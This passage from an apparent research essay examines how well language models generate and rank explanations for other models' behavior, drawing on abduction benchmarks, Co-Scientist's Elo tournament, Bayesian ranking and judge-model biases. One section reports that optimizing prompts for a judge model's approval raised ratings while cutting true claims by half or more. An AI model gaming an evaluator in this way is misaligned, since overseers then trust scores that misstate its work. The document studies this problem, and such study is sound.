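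In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) requires a reasoner to have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before inferring anything, which postpones the inference until late in an inquiry. This is the most practical of the proposals for an explainer because it gives a rule for when to keep looking. However, it sets a higher standard for a language model than for a person, because fifty more hypotheses are easily available to anyone who can ask a model for them.

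### Ways to widen the list

One simple method is to ask several models. For each of the four behaviors, at least one of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 included the cause in its first three guesses every time, so combining three guesses from each would always have included it. But asking the same model twice would have done nearly as well. At the rates in the table, two lists from Opus 4.1 would include planning in poetry about 96 percent of the time, and two lists from Opus 4.5 would include the cause of the language switching about 84 percent of the time. The benefit of a second model was small in this experiment, and it may partly reflect what Opus 4.5 had read about poetry. Models from different companies might miss fewer of the same causes, but this experiment used only Anthropic models.

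Taking many separate samples from one model helps only if the model produces the right idea at least occasionally. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) compares computational models with children who were working out the unintuitive rules of a box. Language models generated hypotheses that handled unreliable evidence well, but they appeared to have a "fairly restrictive prior", meaning a narrow range of ideas. The paper suggests that training on written descriptions of experiment-like tasks may cause this. If the range is that narrow, further samples will mostly repeat the same few ideas.

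An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how a fixed assumption can narrow a search. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a model with a planted behavior that was explained by documents in its pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access seemed to assume that the fault came from later training, so they mainly searched there. More runs of the same agent would probably have repeated the mistake, whereas removing the other data forced the agent to look in the right place. A developer could try something similar by asking separately for causes in the prompt, the model's internal computation, pretraining and fine-tuning.

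A longer list of explanations may not cover more ideas, since it may repeat the same idea in different words. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that proposes differences between two models and checks whether each proposal helps another model tell their responses apart. The pipeline groups proposals that have similar effects on this task, which removes many duplicates, but some overlap can remain. The check also favors long statements that combine differences in tone, style and content. In a guessing test, such a statement might count as correct because one part was right, which would overstate the explainer's coverage.

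Developers can also require an explainer to consider rival hypotheses. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists the hypotheses that experiments have already refuted in its agent's prompt. The agent must say why they failed and take this into account in its next proposal. This should keep it from returning to refuted hypotheses, but it still proposes only one hypothesis at a time. CHIVE's agent has to report the hypotheses it refuted, and in the thorough version it is also instructed to test the most salient competitors as well as its leading hypothesis.

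The rivals in CHIVE serve a real purpose, because plausible ideas often turn out to be wrong. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims about the effects of particular edits. Each investigation could contribute at most two claims about edits that changed the behavior, so at least 1,617 claims concern edits that made little or no difference, even though the agent had considered them promising enough to try. But Karvonen and colleagues did not compare agents with and without the requirement for rivals, so it is unclear how much the requirement helps. The method also does little to find a cause that nobody expects, because a salient competitor is by definition one that comes to mind easily.

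The last option is to add "none of these" to the list. This guarantees that one item is true, but like "nobody broke in", it explains nothing, so it will never be chosen as the best explanation. It is more useful as a probability. If an explainer gives "none of these" a 40 percent chance, the developer has a reason to keep looking before running experiments. The probability is useful only if it is higher when the right cause is missing from the list. The guessing experiment recorded where the first correct hypothesis appeared, which doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 was more doubtful about the four lists whose first three guesses missed the cause of the language switching.

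## How models do on tests of abductive reasoning

Four behaviors are too few to show how well models find causes in general. Researchers have tested abduction far more widely on short stories, detective puzzles, medical cases and computer faults, where someone has already recorded the right answer. Many of these tests also measure how well models generate hypotheses separately from how well they discriminate between them.

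### Four kinds of test

In the simplest tests, a model chooses between two explanations. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Carl, who goes to a store desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. Rude cashiers are a more common cause of frustration than missing tortillas, so a model that looks only at how Carl left will pick the cashier. To choose the correct explanation, it has to connect his frustration with what he came for.

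In the second kind, the model sees the same two facts about Carl and writes its own account of what happened in between.

The third kind of test checks whether a model revises its explanation as evidence arrives. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 27 datasets, includes 57 adapted cases in which a model must name the hacking group behind an attack. The model receives evidence about the group's profile, motives, techniques and past incidents over four to six turns, usually four items at a time. After each turn it names one group, such as APT28, and it can change its earlier answer.

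In the fourth kind of test, the model decides what evidence to seek. On MedQDx, it interviews a patient, played by another language model, for up to 14 turns and then gives a diagnosis. On Cloud-OpsBench, it calls diagnostic tools to find out which component of a cloud computing system failed and how. This is the closest of the four to the work of an explainer agent, which must decide which edit to try next.

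### Scores then and now

Bhagavatula and colleagues collected more than 20,000 pairs of observations like Carl's in a dataset called ART. Crowd workers wrote plausible explanations, and other workers changed up to five words to make them implausible. The wording of such edits can reveal which explanation is implausible, so the researchers kept the pairs of explanations that were hard for a model to tell apart. This cut the best model's accuracy from over 88 percent to 68.9 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for people. Human readers accepted at most 45 percent of the explanations that models of the time wrote, compared with 96 percent of those that people wrote.

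*True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) made the choosing task much harder. It used 191 detective puzzles, averaging about 1,200 words each, from a website where readers pick the culprit from four or five suspects. The average reader is right 47 percent of the time, and the ten best readers are right 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 solved 27 percent of the puzzles when it answered immediately and 38 percent when it reasoned in writing first. Even when the researchers gave it the puzzle author's solution, it picked the right suspect only 83 percent of the time, so some of the puzzles may be faulty.

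Two studies from 2026, AbductionBench and the survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, repeat both tests on newer models. In the survey, Salimi and colleagues ran 11 models on nine datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of GPT-5.4 in the survey and of Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best model in AbductionBench.

| Test | Guessing | First published best | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.8-Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
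| ART, choosing | 50 | 68.9 | 87.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| True Detective | 24 | 38 | 42.9 | 73.3 | 47 |

Models now choose between two short explanations about as well as people do. On the detective puzzles, the best model scores well above the average reader but below the top ten readers. AbductionBench uses only 50 items from each dataset, so a score of 73 percent has a standard error of about 6 points.

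The large gap between the two 2026 scores on True Detective may overstate how much better Gemini is at abductive reasoning. The survey asked every model for a direct answer with one fixed prompt, while Gemini-3.8-Flash has built-in reasoning that users cannot switch off. Memorization may also have contributed to the gap, because the puzzles had been on a public website for more than ten years.

AbductionBench tests eight language models: GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, two larger open-weight models (Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B) and four small ones. It includes no Claude or GPT-6 models. Its averages over all eight models are therefore a poor guide to the best explainers available at the end of 2026, and even its top scores probably understate what those explainers can do.

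### Choosing looks easier than writing

On AbductionBench, models averaged 84.5 percent on ART when they chose an explanation and 38.2 percent when they wrote one. On e-CARE, which also covers everyday causes, they averaged 82.8 and 47.5 percent. These results seem to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who expect a leading model to think of the right cause fairly easily and to have more trouble picking it out.

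Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The judge model compares each written explanation with a single reference answer and gives zero to any explanation that names a different cause. A model that wrote that Carl's bank card was declined would get zero, even though this explains his frustration well. In the survey, Salimi and colleagues had a judge compare GPT-5.4's explanations on ART with human-written ones, and the judge preferred GPT-5.4's 71 percent of the time.

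A similar problem may explain why GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 percent on AbductionRules and 21.5 percent on ProofWriter. Both tests use logic puzzles in which the model must supply a fact that is missing from a set of rules, but in ProofWriter several facts can sometimes complete the puzzle.

Medical diagnosis gives a fairer comparison between choosing an explanation and writing one, because a judge can strictly check the name of a disease. GPT-5.4 did worse at writing. Its top three guesses included the right disease 98.7 percent of the time when it had a list of possible diseases from the dataset DDXPlus, and 63 percent of the time without the list.

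This still doesn't show that choosing between hypotheses will be easy when explaining a model's behavior. The list of diseases always contains the right one, and the wrong candidate on ART is a good explanation that someone deliberately made worse. An explainer has to choose among explanations that a capable model judged plausible, and the right one may not be among them.

Short tests that ask a model to choose an explanation may not require much reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice and a set of probabilities without producing text. It scored 86.7 percent on ART and 88.0 percent on e-CARE, close to the best language models. But it scored only 36 percent on the detective puzzles, about half of Gemini's score, and 50.7 percent on a set of long medical cases, where the best language model scored 74.7 percent. A high score on short stories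 is therefore weak evidence that a model can weigh the many clues in a long transcript.

### When writing out the reasoning helps

On AbductionBench's one-turn tasks, four of the eight models had higher average scores, by up to 10 points, when they wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought) than when they answered directly. Chain-of-thought made little difference for the other four.

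These averages combine large gains and large losses. Reasoning in writing helped most when a model had to chain facts together. On NeuLR, a set of logic problems, it raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 13.3 to 68.0 percent. It often hurt when the model had to propose an open-ended hypothesis. On a task of proposing mechanisms for findings about materials, it lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7 to 64.7 percent. The largest drop, from 40.0 to 2.7 percent for a small Gemma model, was on a task where the answer must match the reference exactly, so the model may have lost points for format as well as reasoning.

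Long reasoning was associated with wrong answers. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5 percent of the time when its reasoning took two steps and 53.1 percent when it took eight. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens, it scored 27.5 percent without written reasoning, 85.8 percent with three or four steps, and 33.3 percent with eight. The decline also appears within single datasets. But hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so cutting the reasoning short might not help. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question would show whether length itself lowers accuracy.

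Salimi and colleagues also looked at how reasoning differed between right and wrong answers. Correct reasoning used more of the evidence (72 percent of the observations, against 61 percent) and compared the candidates more thoroughly. It made almost no difference whether the model argued from the evidence to an explanation or guessed an explanation first and then defended it. Failed reasoning contained more unresolved contradictions, which appeared from the first steps.

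Sometimes a model's answer did not follow from its reasoning. In a puzzle about a murder in a department store fitting room, GPT-5.6-Luna worked through the timeline and called Justin Tanner, the actual murderer, a likely suspect. It then named Ed Puckett as the murderer, though he had left the fitting room before the victim was last seen alive. Developers who read an explainer's reasoning should therefore check that the conclusion follows from it.

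### Asking for evidence

Models score lowest on the tests that take several turns. The best model diagnosed 58 percent of the cases in VivaBench, a simulated oral medical exam. On Cloud-OpsBench, the best model found the fault in 10 percent of cases, and four of the eight models found no faults. Salimi and colleagues ran each case once, with built-in reasoning turned off, or set to a minimum for Gemini. The same models could probably score higher with reasoning on, and developers who use an explainer agent can leave it on.

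A judge model was given the right answer and labeled each question or tool call as relevant or irrelevant to it. Gemini's share of relevant actions fell from 52 percent at the first step to 25 percent at the last one measured, and GPT-5.6-Luna's fell from 37 to 18 percent. The share fell for all eight models, partly because easy cases end early and only the hard ones reach the later steps. The measure may also penalize careful investigation. For example, a doctor might usefully ask about travel to rule out malaria, but a judge told that the patient has asthma may label the question irrelevant.

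The models' first action was relevant in 35 percent of cases. They diagnosed 39.7 percent of those cases correctly, compared with 16.6 percent of the rest. But a model that already suspects the right disease will ask about it first, so this difference doesn't show that better opening questions would produce better diagnoses.

### Sticking with the first answer

On the hacking cases, models rarely corrected a wrong answer when given new evidence. In 78.5 percent of the 400 runs (eight models on 50 cases each), the model named the same group after every turn. Only 7 runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and 2 went the other way. The published accuracies imply that 326 runs began with a wrong answer, so the models corrected about 2 percent of their initial mistakes. The smallest Qwen model changed its answer in 48 percent of its runs but never named the right group.

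Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation, but a lack of knowledge would produce much the same result. A model that knows little about a hacking group won't recognize it from more of its techniques, and may repeat its first guess because it has no better one. A useful control would be to give the model all the evidence at once. If it then did much better, anchoring would be the cause. AbductionBench presents these cases only turn by turn, so it cannot distinguish anchoring from a lack of knowledge.

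Either way, a developer should not assume that an explainer will drop a wrong hypothesis just because the transcript contains evidence against it. This makes CHIVE's instruction to test rival hypotheses more sensible, since it gives the agent a reason to move on from its first idea.

### Simple and needlessly complex answers

Several explanations can fit the same facts, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) scores the simplicity of explanations separately from their correctness. Its questions are about invented categories, so models can't rely on what they already know.

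In one question, David and Brian are sorples, every sorple is a dropant, and every dropant is a gomper. Angela is also a gomper. All three are rainy, and the model must explain why. The simplest answer is that every gomper is rainy. One model answered that every gomper is rainy and every dropant is rainy. This is consistent with the facts given, but the claim about dropants is redundant because every dropant is a gomper.

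Sun and Saparov count an answer as weakly correct if it explains all the observations, and as strongly correct only if it is also the simplest. They then calculate

quality = (average number of observations that each statement in the answer helps to prove) / (the same average for the simplest answer)

and set the quality to 0 if the answer leaves any observation unexplained. For the rainy gompers, this gives:

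| Answer | Observations each statement helps to prove | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Every gomper is rainy | 3 | 1 |
| Every gomper is rainy, and every dropant is rainy | 3 and 2 | 0.83 |
| Every dropant is rainy, and Angela is rainy | 2 and 1 | 0.5 |

All three answers are weakly correct, but only the first is strongly correct. The last one repeats an observation as if it explained itself, another mistake that Sun and Saparov often saw.

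In Sun and Saparov's tests, every model gave the simplest answer more than 80 percent of the time when a question required only one missing statement and had one level of kinds. Questions that required several statements were much harder. When a second level of kinds was added to these harder questions, the accuracy of every model but GPT-4o fell from above 80 percent to below 50, though the average answer grew only from 3.0 statements to 3.5. The newest models tested, o3 and GPT-5.4, did better. In the simpler worlds, these two models nearly always explained all the observations, but they gave the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

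Simplicity is a more reliable guide in the invented worlds than in practice, because the program that writes the questions guarantees that the simplest answer is right. Three human annotators agreed with the quality score on 79 percent of 100 questions, but they were instructed to prefer concise answers. Their agreement therefore supports the score as a measure of concision, but doesn't show that concise explanations are more often true. When the task is to explain a language model's behavior, a penalty on extra statements could remove a real cause. For example, if two phrases in a prompt each raise the rate of a behavior, an explanation that names both is better, but the penalty could favor a shorter one that names only one.

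### When the answer contradicts common beliefs

People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models have a similar bias when they look for explanations. In one item, the premises are that everything that was in a bag is white and that some balls are white. The model chooses between three answers: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation. The expected answer is the first. Other items use rules that contradict common sense, such as a rule that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy.

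GPT-4 got 47 percent right when the rule agreed with common beliefs and 35 percent when it contradicted them. With 66 items in each group, the difference is eight items, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models also did worse on rules that contradicted common beliefs, which makes a real bias more likely. When given eight worked examples, the larger Llama model got 75 percent right overall, and its gap almost disappeared.

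GPT-4's low overall score, 42 percent, is probably due more to the instructions than to its reasoning. It was right on most items where one of the two explanations was correct, but on none of the 108 where the answer was "neither". Many of those 108 items offer a conclusion that follows logically from the rule but doesn't explain the observation. For example, if everything white was in the bag and the balls are white, then the balls were certainly in the bag, but this doesn't explain why they are white. Abe and colleagues count choosing such a conclusion as an error, even though the deduction is valid.

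The study appeared in 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024. They also had to answer within 10 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The results are a reason to test current explainers for belief bias, but they don't show whether those explainers have it.

### What carries over to explaining models

Most of these tests give credit for a single reference answer, but the Russian replies had three true explanations. A judge whose answer key listed only the training fault would have marked the other two wrong.

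The tests also rely heavily on knowledge that models have plenty of. The internet has many stories about frustrated shoppers and descriptions of diseases, but far fewer texts about why a particular language model misbehaved. Everyday associations can even mislead, as the vodka in the prompt did. The AbductionBench dataset closest to explaining a model's behavior is AgentRx, in which a model identifies the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. Finding that step is useful to a developer but doesn't explain why the agent took it.

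There is some evidence that skill at abduction carries over from one kind of problem to another. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a method of training models for abductive reasoning and reports that the improvement transfers, based on tests on 11 tasks that were not in the training, including clinical reasoning and code debugging. Debugging a program is more like explaining a model than solving a detective puzzle is, but a programmer can read the source code to see what the program does, and a model's weights can't be read in the same way.

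Skill at deduction may not carry over well to abduction. Salimi and colleagues' survey collected results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 80 percent on deductive tasks and 42.5 percent on abductive ones. Many models that did well on deduction did poorly on abduction. The datasets differ in difficulty, so the size of the gap means little, but high deduction scores alone are not a good reason for a developer to choose a model as an explainer.

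Stories and puzzles also give a model no way to check its ideas. While working on the department store murder, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote that it needed to look at the security footage. The puzzle has no footage, so Salimi and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the model's reasoning. An explainer agent, however, can get more evidence by editing the prompt and running the target model again. The multi-turn tests come closer to this, but their models can only ask questions or read recorded results and can't change anything to see what happens. Investigations like CHIVE's would test more directly whether models revise their hypotheses. Researchers could record the agent's leading hypothesis before each experiment and count how often it abandons one that the results have contradicted.

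## Ranking candidates before they are tested

An explainer can write a hundred candidate explanations in minutes, but testing them takes more time and compute. Testing a prompt explanation takes only an edit to the prompt and a few dozen new responses, while testing a training explanation may require retraining the model. Developers therefore have to decide which candidates to test first, usually before they have any experimental results.

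There is little evidence so far on how well models rank explanations of other models' behavior. There is more from science, where AI systems propose and rank hypotheses and people have since tested some of them in experiments.

### Scores, matches and probabilities

The simplest method is to have a judge model score each candidate on its own, for example from 1 to 10 for plausibility. This takes one call per candidate, but the judge may give most of them a 7 or an 8, which is too little difference to rank them usefully. Comparing candidates directly avoids this. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models generate hypotheses, uses comparisons for its main ranking and separate scores to diagnose what is wrong with an answer.

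A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, so comparing every pair is expensive. The Elo system, which comes from chess, estimates a ranking from only some of the matches. If candidates A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and A's rating after the match is

new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose the malformed-data explanation of the Russian replies enters at 1200 and meets the vodka theory, which has reached 1400. Its expected score is 0.24. With K at 32, a win would raise it by 24 points to 1224 and lower the vodka theory to 1376. A loss would cost it only 8 points, because the ratings already predicted a loss.

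An Elo rating measures only what the judge prefers. If the judge favors simple, vivid stories, the vodka theory will keep winning, and more matches will only make its high rating more stable. The judge's preferences may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no set of ratings can represent.

The third method multiplies how probable a candidate was beforehand by how well it fits the evidence. By Bayes' rule,

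P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / (the sum of this product over all candidates)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before considering evidence E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. Suppose a developer has seen only the Russian reply, and then learns that the model has also answered English prompts in Korean and Arabic. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

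| Candidate | Prior | Probability of the evidence if true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "vodka" triggers Russian | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Faulty multilingual training data | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 50% |
| A random slip in picking tokens | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 25% |

The training explanation rises from last place to first because only it would lead us to expect replies in Korean. But this result depends on the prior. If the developer had given faulty data a prior of 2 percent and kept the other two in proportion, its posterior would be about 16 percent, still the lowest of the three. The posteriors also add up to 100 percent only because the calculation leaves out causes that nobody listed, so the problem of the bad lot remains.

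A less probable candidate is sometimes worth testing first because its test takes much less effort. If each test reliably detects its own candidate, testing in order of probability divided by effort, highest first, finds the cause with the least effort on average. In this example, the vodka theory is half as probable as faulty data, but replacing one word takes far less than half the effort of retraining a model, so the developer should try replacing the word first.

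Sometimes several candidates fit the evidence equally well, so only their priors can separate them. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies such problems by having a program list every hypothesis consistent with the observations. As the number of valid hypotheses grew, language models could still give valid answers, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the possible answers. A model may therefore choose its favorite from only a few of the hypotheses that fit the evidence.

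A wrong candidate can fit the visible data better than the right one. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark with 351 mechanisms planted in generated data. Some are Simpson's reversals, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup reverses when the groups are combined. A model that uses only the combined data would rank the wrong hypothesis first.

### Google's hypothesis tournament

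Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a team of agents, built on Gemini 2.0, that write, review, rank and revise hypotheses for a research goal. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The ranking agent compares highly rated hypotheses in simulated debates of several turns, and lower-rated ones in a single short comparison. It is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritizes new and highly rated ones. A revised hypothesis joins the tournament without replacing the original, so a good idea isn't lost if its revision is worse.

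The Elo rating comes entirely from the judge, and the tournament has no equivalent of the Bayesian table. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a Bayesian system, points out that Co-Scientist assigns no explicit probabilities to rival mechanisms and has no step for designing experiments to tell them apart.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. The later hypotheses may have been better, or the system may only have become better at producing hypotheses that its judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues therefore ran the system on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Higher-rated answers were right more often on average, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 percent of the time.

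The system was much worse at recognizing correct hypotheses drawn from recent biology papers. Gottweis and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a correct hypothesis gets a higher review score than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary reviews reached 0.521, and reviews that took account of common mistakes in earlier reviews reached 0.597.

Human experts did not strongly favor Co-Scientist either. On 11 research goals, they ranked its outputs and those of three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large most of the time. Four judge models also put Co-Scientist first.

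Laboratory tests are better evidence than any of these ratings. Oncologists chose five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukemia, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. In a second round, restricted to drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukemia, experts chose three and one worked. That drug, KIRA6, halved the growth of one leukemia cell line at 10 nanomolar. Halving growth took 180 nanomolar in non-leukemia control cells, but 870 and 1,750 in two other leukemia lines, so a dose high enough to halve growth in those two lines would also harm the control cells. In a separate project on liver scarring, two of three drugs worked in miniature livers grown from human cells.

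The six successes out of eleven don't show how well the tournament ranks candidates, because experts picked the drugs from lists that Co-Scientist had already filtered, and nobody tested candidates from the bottom of the ranking. If those would have succeeded just as often, the ranking added nothing. To evaluate the ranking, a laboratory would have to test some low-ranked candidates too, preferably without telling the staff which candidates were ranked high or low.

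One result is evidence about the ranking itself. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of mobile DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question their collaborators had already answered but not published. Its top-ranked hypothesis was the collaborators' answer, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. This is impressive, but it is a single case.

### Systems that analyze their own results

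Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, uses experimental results to revise its hypotheses. Ghareeb, Chang and Mitchener (2025) report in *Robin* that the system proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping retinal cells clear debris. Humans ran the laboratory tests, and Robin analyzed the data. It identified ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use that nobody had proposed for this disease. A follow-up experiment then suggested a gene that might explain the effect. Revising hypotheses this way makes the initial ranking less important, because a wrong top choice can be replaced after testing.

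Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, runs long investigations that combine data analysis with reading the literature. In *Kosmos* (2025), experts checked a sample of statements from its reports and judged about 79 percent of them accurate. That figure isn't the share of its hypotheses that were true, because the sample mixed interpretations with data analysis results and summaries of published work, and only the interpretations resemble explanations. An expert could also mark a statement as supported after reproducing the analysis, without running a new experiment.

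*When AI Does Science* (2025) applies stricter tests to three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology. For example, it compares a claimed correlation with those that would arise by chance in simulated data. The results were mixed, and the paper warns that fluent writing can be mistaken for careful reasoning.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

Laboratory successes involve few hypotheses, and people usually choose which ones to test. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) avoided this selection by assigning ideas at random. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and the rest by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated the ideas from their descriptions alone.

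Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper about the results. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

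| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up scoring lower, and their scores fell significantly more. The final scores don't establish that the AI ideas were worse, because the remaining differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

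The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see whether it beat existing methods, and they noticed missing baselines and how much computing power the method needed. So the early ratings partly measured what Lipton called loveliness, and a judge could overrate an explanation of a model's behavior in the same way.

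Some of the AI ideas also called for more work than anyone could finish in three months. For six of them, the researchers used automatic grading instead of the proposed study with human raters. Leaving these six out did not change the main result.

The ideas rated highest before testing did not tend to do best afterwards. This is a more direct test of the ranking than a drop in average scores, which can leave the order of the ideas unchanged. The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.32. Ratings like these may carry a little information, but a developer who used them to choose which ideas to test would probably do little better than picking at random.

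### Predicting which idea will win

Models can get better at ranking untested ideas if they learn from past outcomes. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models pairs of competing ideas from published papers and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right 52 percent of the time, and other leading models of the time did about as badly. These scores are low partly because each pair was presented in both orders and inconsistent answers were counted as wrong. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, a system based on GPT-4.1 that could also search older papers was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new ones.

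Human experts also found the task hard. On 45 pairs from their own research areas, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9 percent of the time and the system 64.4 percent, a difference of seven pairs. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the evidence that the skill extends to new ideas is encouraging but weak.

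A judge of candidate explanations could learn in a similar way from finished investigations. CHIVE's records would be a natural source, because they pair thousands of claims about prompt edits with measured effects. The judge might still do badly on kinds of behavior that nobody had investigated.

Training a judge to agree with experts is easier than training it to predict how ideas will turn out, since it requires no experiments, but the two goals are different. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals with labels from experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with these labels about 77 percent of the time, and the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agrees 60 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares the researchers' preferences, and in the study by Si and colleagues, experts' preferences did little to predict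 how ideas turned out.

### What judge models reward wrongly

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) measured what happens when a system optimizes for a judge's approval. The study used two databases that record the performance of every neural network in a fixed collection. Models proposed claims about these networks, such as that a certain change helps more when another setting is high, and Yang and Shi could look up whether each claim was true.

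They then had an optimizer rewrite the instructions and steps for proposing claims to raise Claude Opus's ratings of the claims' novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models that proposed claims, on both databases, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46 to 68 percent. This came from a single optimizer run, but it was consistent across models and is a strong reason not to train an explainer on a judge's ratings alone.

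Choosing among claims in a separate step worked better. Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and then kept 10 in a second call. The share of true claims was 83 percent, compared with 79 percent when Sonnet simply wrote ten. Yang and Shi also measured whether the claims were true more often than other models expected:

excess truth = sum over claims of (T − π)

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that the claim is true, as estimated by a panel of other models and corrected for the panel's usual errors. If π is 0.3, a true claim adds 0.7 to the total and a false one subtracts 0.3. Selection raised the total by 1.77 per run, but about ten recurring claims accounted for much of the gain. The gain was not statistically significant when Sonnet's own probabilities replaced the panel's.

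How Yang and Shi asked for probabilities also mattered. At first they asked the panel only how likely an effect was to be higher under some condition. Scores based on these answers seemed to confirm that Claude models proposed better claims after reading some experimental results. When they later asked for the probabilities of a higher effect, a lower effect and no consistent difference, the apparent improvement disappeared. An explainer that ranks candidates by stated probabilities could make the same error, so it should estimate the probabilities of all the rivals together.

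Judge models often rate an idea as new when it is only unfamiliar to them. When Co-Scientist's reviewing agent could not search the web, it gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With search, the average fell to 2.38. Planting items with a known answer, as Gottweis and colleagues did here, is a good way to test whether a judge's scores are accurate. Novelty may also be the wrong thing to reward. Yang and Shi cite earlier work in which ideas that judges rated as more novel tended to fare worse in hindsight.

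Good writing is another misleading cue. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research proposals with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. A judge that rewards polish will therefore favor AI-written candidates for their writing, which is likely to be their strongest quality. Giving the judge plain and polished versions of the same explanation would test for this, since any consistent preference must come from the style.

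Judges may also prefer candidates that resemble their own writing, and using several judges only partly solves this. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models to choose between directions for future research. Several models shared preferences that differed from those of the papers' human authors. If all the judges share a bias, their agreement is not independent evidence. The four judge models that put Co-Scientist first may have such a bias, even though two of them came from OpenAI, so their agreement calls for caution. Biases also change with the task, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that judge models need to be checked against human ratings on each task.

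Position bias is the easiest bias to detect, because one only has to swap the two candidates and ask the judge again. With a simple prompt, Co-Scientist's judge tended to favor whichever hypothesis came second, but the debate format almost removed this bias. Wen and colleagues tested for another bias by adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, which made little difference to their system's accuracy.

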